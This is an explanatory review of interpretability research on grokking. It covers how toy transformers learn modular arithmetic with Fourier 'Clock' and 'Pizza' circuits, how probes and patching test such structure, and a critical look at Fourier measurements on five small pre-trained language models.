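# Grokking in Toy Networks and the Search for the Same Structure in Pre-Trained Language Models

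## Grokking, Fourier structure and probes

In grokking, a neural network first fits its training examples and generalises to unseen examples only after much more training. Researchers know it best from toy networks, which are small networks trained from scratch on one narrow task, usually arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed one of these networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and found that it places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Several groups have since looked for similar circles in pre-trained language models, which are trained to predict text that includes arithmetic only incidentally.

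The toy network of Nanda and colleagues has a single layer and was trained only to add two numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113. After training, it gets nearly every pair right. Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion adjustable weights, receives the text "327+471=" and continues it, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The research page *LLM Internals for Math Reasoning* asks whether the structure that explains grokking in toy networks also appears inside pre-trained models and, if it does, why those models do not generalise as the toy ones do.

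### Clock arithmetic and the late jump

Modular arithmetic works like a clock. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 comes to 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Because 112 is next to 0, these numbers fit naturally on a circle rather than a line.

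The symbols given to the network don't encode that shape. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave their networks each number as a separate symbol without internal structure, so at the start of training, 7 is no more like 8 than like 92. The network has to learn any order among the symbols from the equations.

Power and colleagues were the first to report grokking, and their best-known training curve comes from division modulo 97. They trained a small network on half of all the equations and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps. Test accuracy barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), one of the researchers found the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before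 a holiday. The name is the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding.

The modulo-113 network shows a less extreme version of the same pattern. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%.

The delay before generalisation depends on the amount of data and on weight decay, a training penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero. Pearce and colleagues varied the settings across more than a thousand small models trained on a simpler task, deciding whether the number of 1s among the first three digits of a string is odd. With too little weight decay, the models only memorised the training data. More weight decay produced the late jump in test performance, still more made training and test performance improve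 together, and too much stopped the models from learning anything. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Power and colleagues, however, had turned weight decay off for their million-step curve to show how late generalisation can start.

Grokking refers to when a network generalises, not to the circles it contains at the end of training, and the two need not occur together. With enough training data, the networks of Nanda and colleagues generalise without any delay, and a language model might represent numbers on circles without having gone through a grokking phase.

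### Inside a transformer

The toy network and Gemma are both transformers, the standard architecture for language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer in terms of one running sum, which is the most useful description here.

A transformer works on tokens, the pieces that software splits text into. The Llama 3 models have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Gemma splits numbers into digits. The model starts by looking up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). An embedding has 128 numbers in the modulo-113 network and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

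Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP, or feed-forward block. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one, which is how information about 327 and 471 can reach the equals sign. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. For a sum, the model produces the start of its answer from the stream at the equals sign, and many experiments measure the stream there. All these intermediate values are called activations.

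### Looking for repetition along the number line

Each coordinate of the embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999 can be read as a sequence, with one value per number. If a coordinate is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, its sequence has period 2 and encodes parity. If it depends only on the last digit, its sequence repeats every ten numbers. In a real model, no single coordinate is likely to be this regular, so detecting repetition requires a method that examines all the coordinates at once.

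The discrete Fourier transform does this. For a chosen period T, it multiplies the embedding of each number n by the value at n of a wave that repeats every T steps, and adds up the products. Where the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave, the products pile up; where they do not, the products cancel. Parity is the easiest case. The wave is +1, −1, +1, −1, and the result is simply the sum of all the even numbers' embeddings minus the sum of all the odd ones'. For longer periods a sine and a cosine are both necessary, since the repetition may start anywhere in its cycle. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write the whole operation as

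F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1,

where e(n) is the embedding of n, N is the number of tokens (1,000 here) and ν = 1/T is the frequency. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency. A "spike at period 10" means that the power at ν = 1/10 stands out above the power at neighbouring frequencies.

Spikes tend to appear in groups. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, plus a constant, so a model that tracks last digits can show several spikes for that one reason.

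A Fourier feature is a direction or plane in the activations along which n appears as a sine or cosine with a fixed period. With the sine on one axis and the cosine on the other, the numbers lie on a circle, so papers in this field describe these features as both waves and circles. Fourier concentration is the share of a representation's variation that falls on a few frequencies. It is very high in the modulo-113 network, where only six of the 56 possible frequencies have appreciable weight in the embeddings.

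The toy network's waves complete a whole number of turns in 113 steps because its task is arithmetic modulo 113. The spikes that Fu and colleagues find in language models are at periods 2, 5 and 10, which fit decimal notation. Both kinds of model therefore lay numbers out on circles with a handful of periods, but the circles are different.

### Probes

A Fourier transform describes a whole set of embeddings, while a probe works on one activation at a time. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations at one layer and position, and label each with the quantity of interest. They then fit the probe on part of this collection and score it on the rest.

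Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared several kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model 800 three-digit additions and saved the residual stream at the equals sign. They trained the probes on 70% of the cases to predict the first digit of the answer, and scored them on the other 30%.

- Their linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and rounds it to the nearest whole number.
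- A logistic probe has a separate set of weights for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest total.
- A circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point in a plane, and converts the angle of that point into a digit, with a full turn for ten digits.

The linear probe did badly at every layer. The logistic and circular probes rose to about 92% in the last few layers. Geometry offers a natural explanation: if ten digits lie around a circle, no single direction puts them in order from 0 to 9, because any straight line across the circle passes the digits on both sides at once. The circular probe has far fewer weights than the logistic one and did as well, which is some evidence that the digits really do lie on a circle. The logistic probe's success is no such evidence, since it would also read ten clusters in some other arrangement. (Usage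 varies between papers. What Fu and colleagues call a linear probe is logistic regression, so a "linear probe" that works in one paper and fails in another may not be the same instrument.)

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained circular probes. They assigned each digit t the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10) on a circle and used least squares to fit a linear map from activations to those points. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others, counting a number as correct only if every digit was correct. On Llama 3 8B, the probes got 91% of the test numbers right. A probe that placed the whole value on a single circle, rather than working digit by digit, got less than 1% right.

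Raw accuracies can mislead because guessing is easier for some targets than for others. Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a kappa of 10% for parity and 50% for the last digit.

### Ablation and patching

A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it from the network's activations, even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's answer changes.

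Ablation removes part of an activation. The crude method is to overwrite that part with zeros, but it is more common to use its average over many inputs, so that it no longer distinguishes one sum from another. Patching replaces the part with the same part from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One saves an activation from the Louvre run, inserts it into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the output shifts from Rome towards Paris. Similarly, one could insert an activation from 25+14 into the run on 23+14. If the answer changes from 37 to 39, the inserted part carried the difference between 23 and 25. Ablation cannot isolate that difference, because it also removes whatever else the part held. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats "interchange intervention"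 as another name for patching.

Either method can target a small subspace, such as the plane that holds one circle. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) split the activation h into the part inside the subspace and the remainder, then replace the inside part with its mean (ablation) or with the corresponding part of a donor activation (patching). They repeat this on random subspaces of the same dimension, since any disturbance might do some damage. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because other model components sometimes take over when researchers disable the one that normally does the job.

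### Four claims about a structure

A statement like "language models represent numbers on circles" can mean any of four things: that the structure is present, that a probe can read a number from it, that it correlates with correct answers, or that the model computes with it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and in some cases one holds without the next.

Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's number embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a probe for the last digit did no better than chance on them. A spike in the Fourier spectrum is necessary for such a probe to work, but they prove that it is not sufficient.

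A model can also write the wrong digit when a probe can read the correct one from its stream. Sun and colleagues balanced their 800 sums so that Gemma's first digit was wrong in half of them. Probes trained on the correct digit still reached over 90% accuracy in the late layers, about as high as probes trained on the digit Gemma actually produced. "Goes with correct answers" is a claim about correlation. It could mean that, within one model, the structure is clearer on the problems the model gets right, or that, across models, those with more structure score higher. Neither would establish a cause, because a model with more or better training could easily have both tidier number embeddings and better arithmetic.

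Causal use is the most demanding of the four, and the results are often partial. Levy and Geva reversed the two circle coordinates of a single digit in Llama 3 8B, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add 0. It gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. That is far more than the 0.1% they expected from random replacement, but far less than the 91% accuracy with which their probes could read the digits. Even complete success would not show that the model adds using the circle, because it could compute the sum by other means and only store the result on a circle. Changing the circle would then still change the answer.

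Kumar and colleagues use slightly different criteria. They also test whether a shape belongs to the quantity under study or to a related one, and they don't test for a link with correct answers because they analyse only problems that the model solves. Of the 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing that they tested on all their criteria, 46 passed every one.

The modulo-113 network is the standard for comparison. Nanda and colleagues found that its error rose sharply when they removed any one of its five main frequencies from the output scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

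## What grokked networks learn: modular addition and multiplication

The modulo-113 network adds two numbers by turning them into angles, adding the angles and finding the number at the resulting angle. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) renamed it the Clock, and most later papers use that name. On a clock face, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours make 90 degrees. The total of 390 degrees points the same way as 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. A full turn doesn't change the direction, so the procedure needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

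### The Clock algorithm

The network relies on five circles at once, one for each of its key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. For each frequency, the network does the following:

1. The embedding matrix converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
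2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these four values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, according to the identities
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The final matrices give every candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
   and add up the scores from the five frequencies.

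Combining the angles is difficult because it requires multiplying a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b, which weighted sums alone cannot do. Scoring is easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store.

For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 is at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 = 1,400, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The number 20 is at 54/113. Adding these gives 98/113, which is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98.

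The right answer makes a+b−c a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer's total score is 5. The table gives rounded scores for some wrong answers by their distance from the right one.

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
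| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

A single frequency would separate the candidates poorly. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, because eight steps go 112/113 of the way round the circle. The network would need enormous weights to turn that gap of less than 0.002 into a confident prediction, and weight decay penalises such weights. Adding frequency 35 widens the gap, because it contributes −0.99 at a distance of 8. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the two at a distance of 16, and the right answer scores about 2.4 more than they do.

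### Evidence that the network works this way

To establish that the network really adds angles, Nanda and colleagues followed the computation through each part of it.

The attention heads compute some of the products the network needs. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b, and a's share is roughly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. This formula accounts for 98% to 99% of the variation in each head's attention. The head multiplies these shares by the information it copies from the two positions. In two of the four heads, that information consists mostly of waves with the head's own frequency, so these heads multiply waves by waves. The other two heads amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads compensate for it.

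In the MLP, products and sums of waves at a single frequency explain over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains between 93% and 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations. The network weights the frequencies unequally, with amplitudes ranging from about 42 for frequency 35 to about 67 for frequency 42.

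The strongest evidence comes from replacing parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts they should contain. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the part of the MLP's output along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.7).

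Four other networks with the same design but new random starting weights also learned the algorithm, though with different key frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found the same sparse spectra and circular embeddings in a transformer and two plain MLPs trained on addition modulo 97.

### Progress measures

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, so they could check how far the algorithm had developed in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is calculated with only the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies left in the output scores, and it falls as the Clock becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the Clock even for examples it has memorised.

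For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorises without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss stay flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, which shows that the Clock is forming. Test loss drops suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that had been interfering with the new circuit. The late jump in grokking therefore comes mostly from this clean-up, well after the circles have formed.

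As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok. Using their method on a language model would therefore first require a comparable account of how the finished model does the task.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues asked whether every network that learns modular addition learns the Clock. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight all positions equally, which rules out the multiplication in the attention heads. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and usually placed the numbers on circles.

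The network with fixed attention follows what they call the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which needs only addition. Trigonometry gives the position of this midpoint as

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front sets the distance from the centre, and if it is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 9 + 11 all equal 8. The first two pairs have midpoints towards 4 o'clock, and the third has its midpoint on the opposite side, towards 10 o'clock. The disc therefore divides into pairs of opposite slices, one pair for each answer, which gives the method its name.

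To read the answer, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint, so that opposite directions coincide. The MLP can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and its neurons can easily form an absolute value. The final score of a candidate c at one frequency is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is a weakness of the Pizza because it shrinks to zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but the midpoint is the same for both sums because each pair's midpoint is at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

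This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. When they reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles, and its errors with a single circle did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

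They then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary. The learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks needed more flexible attention for the switch to occur. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with the Clock on certain circles and the Pizza on others.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The test for circularity required the four main components of the embeddings to be almost pure waves, so some of the networks that failed it may have had imperfect circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work. A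 network can thus add perfectly without clean circles, so a language model that lacks them might still have a general method.

### A common template

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract procedure. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory that recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both lists.

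The theorem doesn't apply directly to 113, because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues replace its exact lists with approximate ones. On the circle with frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 7 are 15 and 112, each eight steps away modulo 113, followed by 23 and 104. A neuron tuned to this frequency responds to a group of such neighbours, which narrows the answer to that group. A neuron with another frequency narrows it to a different group, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share. This also describes the table of scores above, where 8 and 16 score close to the right answer on one circle and far below it on another.

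The account predicts that if a network's frequencies are random, the number it needs to score the right answer clearly above the others grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 113, the theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs over a wide range of moduli, and the counts followed a logarithmic curve. In networks trained modulo 66, which, unlike 113, is not prime, they also found a bias toward frequencies that divide the modulus, where the approximate groups become exact.

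In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to the MLP neurons at one frequency. In both networks the inputs formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. Adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces this shape. They conclude that the pure Clock, in which the sum is already on a circle when it reaches the MLP, does not arise in practice.

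The disagreement is partly about where to measure. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs, after the non-linear function, which can itself create products of waves. But they also reported multiplication inside two attention heads, and the two accounts differ on how much this multiplication contributes. The accounts agree that numbers enter as points on a few circles and that candidate answers get scores that peak at the correct sum. Circles in a language model's number embeddings would match only the first of these features.

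### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Circles suit addition because adding a fixed amount is a rotation. Multiplying by a fixed amount moves different numbers by different distances. For example, doubling modulo 7 moves 1 forward one place, 2 forward two and 3 forward three, so it is not a rotation. It becomes one if the numbers are relabelled using powers of 3. Modulo 7, these powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat, so each number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent, called its discrete logarithm to base 3. Multiplying by a fixed amount adds a fixed amount to this exponent.

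| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave: + for even exponents, − for odd | + | + | − | + | − | − |

To multiply two numbers, one adds their exponents, as with ordinary logarithms. For 4 × 5 the exponents are 4 and 5, which add up to 9. Since the powers repeat every six steps, 9 is equivalent to 3, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. This matches direct calculation, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Zero must be left out because it is not a power of 3. The same method works for any prime modulus with a suitable base, so a network that placed numbers on circles by exponent could multiply with the Clock.

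For some time, networks seemed to do something else. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The addition and subtraction networks had sparse spectra, but the multiplication network seemed to use all frequencies about equally. They concluded that multiplication needs a different representation but did not try to work out its algorithm.

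Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, repeated the Fourier analysis with the numbers ordered by their exponents when written as powers of 3 modulo 113. The network had the same design and training settings as the modulo-113 addition network, but learned to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 instead. Nguyen measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies have equal strength and approaches 1 when one dominates.

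| | Ordinary order | Exponent order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four key frequencies, out of 56 possible, are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 is the simplest because it only separates even exponents from odd ones.

The network and its weights are the same in both columns, and only the order of the numbers differs. In the modulo-7 example, the wave in the last row of the table alternates between plus and minus in exponent order, but in ordinary order it reads + + − + − −, which has no obvious rhythm. With a 0 added for the number zero, its ordinary Fourier transform modulo 7 has equal power at all six non-zero frequencies. For every prime, a perfect circle in exponent order has a similarly flat spectrum in ordinary order. The pattern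 that Furuta and colleagues found is therefore roughly what a discrete-log Clock would produce under their analysis.

One of their own experiments also fits this reading. When they froze the embeddings from a multiplication network and trained the other layers on addition, learning became harder. When they instead froze the layers between the embeddings and the output, learning became faster, both from multiplication to addition and from addition to multiplication. If both networks add angles and differ only in which angle each number gets, we would expect the middle layers to transfer but not the embeddings.

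Nguyen's evidence is less complete than that of Nanda and colleagues. It consists of regularities in the weights and activations, and Nguyen reports no experiment that removes the four frequencies to see whether accuracy falls. In follow-up runs, Nguyen found the mechanism for ten primes between 59 and 113, but with modulus 113, only about 80% of random starting points led to it. It is still unknown what the networks from the other 20% learned.

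Other researchers have reached the same basis independently. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) had already reordered the numbers in a similar way to explain how a different kind of learning system multiplies. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, studied the main directions in which a network's weights move during training and measured which inputs a small step in each direction affects most. The effect followed a single frequency for addition, but for multiplication it did so only after Xu relabelled the numbers by exponent. For a² + b², Xu found no simple ordering of the numbers that produced a clean wave, so a simple basis may not exist for every task.

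For anyone probing a language model, this makes negative results hard to interpret. A flat spectrum may mean that the model has no regular structure, or that the numbers are in the wrong order for the structure to show. A circular probe that expects the numbers in their usual order would find only noise in Nguyen's network, even though the network is as regular as one that adds. (The search for a discrete-log basis in language models belongs with the evidence on specialisation, further on.)

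### Several operations in one network

Language models learn addition and multiplication with the same weights, so networks trained on several operations are a closer comparison than networks that only add. Furuta and colleagues trained one transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97. It eventually generalised on all three, but it needed more than the 30% of possible examples that had been enough for each operation alone. It also improved more slowly on multiplication than on the other two. Its weights combined the patterns found in the three single-task networks.

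*Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, ICML 2026 workshop) reports that a network that learns both addition and subtraction uses the same frequencies for both. This makes sense, because subtracting is rotating backwards on the same circles. Addition and multiplication need different circles, one set in ordinary order and one in exponent order, and the network puts both sets into the same embedding dimensions. Dalal and colleagues call the two spectra entangled and note that this makes it harder to intervene on one operation without disturbing the other.

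Penalizing the size of the Fourier coefficients in different groups of embedding dimensions during training undid the entanglement. The penalty pushed most of the coefficients to zero, and the spectra of the operations separated. Ordinary training therefore produces the entanglement, but the tasks do not require it. The same kind of penalty also let networks skip the grokking delay and train up to three times faster.

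*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this, though both findings can be true. In networks that learn addition, multiplication and a² + b² with shared layers and a separate output layer for each task, it finds that the tasks occupy nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between the weights of different output layers was below 0.08, where 0 means a right angle. Two circles can lie in perpendicular planes and still spread over the same 128 coordinates, just as two perpendicular lines on a sheet of paper can both run diagonally. Zeroing individual coordinates would then damage both operations, whereas removing one plane could affect only one. Tests for separate structures in a language model therefore need to examine directions as well as individual neurons or coordinates.

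Perpendicular parts of a network can still be related. Since a² + b² equals (a+b)² − 2ab, a network could compute it from the sum and product of a and b. Xu found that the part responsible for a² + b² depended more on the waves typical of addition in a network trained on all three operations together than in one trained on a² + b² alone.

The order of training also matters. In *Biregular Sparse Initialization Shifts the Rate and Shape of Compositional Escape*, Castellon and Biswas trained two-layer transformers on addition until they generalised, then introduced multiplication. The networks typically got stuck at about 43% accuracy, but 11 of 15 runs got past this plateau when most of the starting weights were set to zero in a particular regular pattern.

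## Fourier measurements on five small pre-trained models

Hongchao Zhang, an engineer whose doctoral research at Washington University in St. Louis was on learning-based control, applied the measurements developed for toy networks directly to five small language models. Zhang's own project page, *LLM Internals for Math Reasoning*, reports the results in summary tables with short comments. No paper or public code seems to exist, so some details that affect the interpretation are missing, but the tables contain enough numbers to check several of the conclusions.

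### The models and the measurement

Three of the models, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, belong to Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studying language models. The other two are Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from Alibaba, with 500 million weights, and SmolLM2-135M-Instruct from Hugging Face, with 135 million. "Instruct" means that a model was further trained to follow instructions, which the Pythia models were not. All five are tiny compared with current commercial models.

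For comparison, Zhang used a toy network that had grokked addition modulo 59. *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, a companion page, describes it as a one-layer transformer much like the modulo-113 network. It generalised after about 55,000 training passes through 30% of the pairs. Removing about ten Fourier directions cut its accuracy by 97.3%, so this network does depend on its circles.

Zhang froze the language models, trained linear probes to predict (a + b) mod 59 from token embeddings and residual streams, and measured Fourier concentration at each layer. The page gives no probe accuracies, so the argument depends on the concentration. Zhang defines this as the share of power in the five strongest of the 59 Fourier terms for the values 0 to 58. The definition comes from the companion page and is consistent with the random baseline of 0.085, or 5/59. Each wave takes up two terms, so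 five terms cover only two or three frequencies.

| Model | Concentration, ordinary order | Concentration, exponent order | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.355 | 0.197 | 0.03% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.382 | 0.225 | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 0.398 | 0.203 | 0.00% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.373 | 0.239 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.450 | 0.321 | 45.2% |
| Random baseline | 0.085 | 0.085 | – |
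| Grokked toy network | 0.976 | 0.095 | 100% |

In ordinary order, the language models score between 0.36 and 0.45. That is four to five times the random baseline and less than half the toy network's score. Zhang concludes that the structure is weak but real. (The scores for multiplication are similar.)

### What else could produce these scores

The random baseline is the score for pure noise. A model's number representations can be far from noise without containing any circles, and two simple arrangements score higher than all five language models.

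If a model places the numbers 0 to 58 along a straight line in order of size, the lowest frequencies dominate the Fourier spectrum, and the five strongest terms hold about 80% of the power after the mean is removed. If such a line accounted for 38% to 51% of a representation's variation and the rest was noise, the results would cover the whole range in the table.

The other arrangement depends only on the last digit. Qwen and SmolLM2 split numbers into digits, so 47 enters as a 4 and a 7 and has no embedding of its own. If each of the ten digits has a random vector and every number takes the vector of its last digit, the concentration is about 0.49. An untrained network could therefore score higher than Qwen if Zhang took the measurements where the last digit of a number enters. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) recommends that researchers who treat a successful linear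 probe as a sign of learning also try the probe on a random network and on the raw input. Both baselines would be useful here.

The strongest frequencies would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhang reports only the totals. A number line would put most of the power at the longest periods, while a last-digit pattern would put it near periods 10 and 5. The toy network's frequencies are unrelated to decimal notation.

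The exponent-order column is a partial control, because exponent order scrambles the numbers with respect to addition. The toy network's score falls to 0.095 in this order, almost the random baseline. The language models still score between 0.20 and 0.32, so much of their concentration doesn't depend on having the numbers in their usual order. This may be because their variation lies along a few dominant directions, which makes a spectrum uneven in any order. Their scores are 0.13 to 0.20 higher in the usual order than in exponent order. Qwen, by far the best of the five at addition, has the smallest difference.

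### The correlation with accuracy

Zhang reports a correlation of r = 0.994 between concentration and addition accuracy "on Qwen", where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. The page doesn't state how many points the calculation used or what varied between them. Since they all come from one model, they may differ in the wording of the prompt, as Zhang compares six templates elsewhere on the page. The number of points matters because two unrelated quantities would reach a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 7% of the time with three points but less than once in 10,000 times with six.

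Across the four models in the table with a reported accuracy, the correlation between concentration and accuracy is about 0.90. With only four points, unrelated quantities would correlate that strongly about one time in ten. The correlation also depends entirely on Qwen, and falls to −0.10 without it. Pythia-410M has a higher concentration than SmolLM2 but gets nothing right, while SmolLM2 gets 3.9%. Replacing raw concentration with the difference between ordinary and exponent order changes the correlation across all four models to −0.61. The sign therefore depends on the measure, though four models are too few for either correlation to mean much.

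Zhang reports three different accuracies for Qwen: 45.2% in the main table, 41% in the analysis of where the answer forms, and 37% with a plain prompt in the comparison of templates. Different samples or scoring rules might explain the discrepancy, which Zhang doesn't discuss. A Pythia score of 0.03% is a single correct answer if Zhang tested all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers from 0 to 58. A model that answered "58" every time would get 59 pairs right, or 1.7%. Scores this far below a constant guess suggest that the Pythia models rarely produced a number in the expected form. If so, their low scores are poor evidence about their ability to add.

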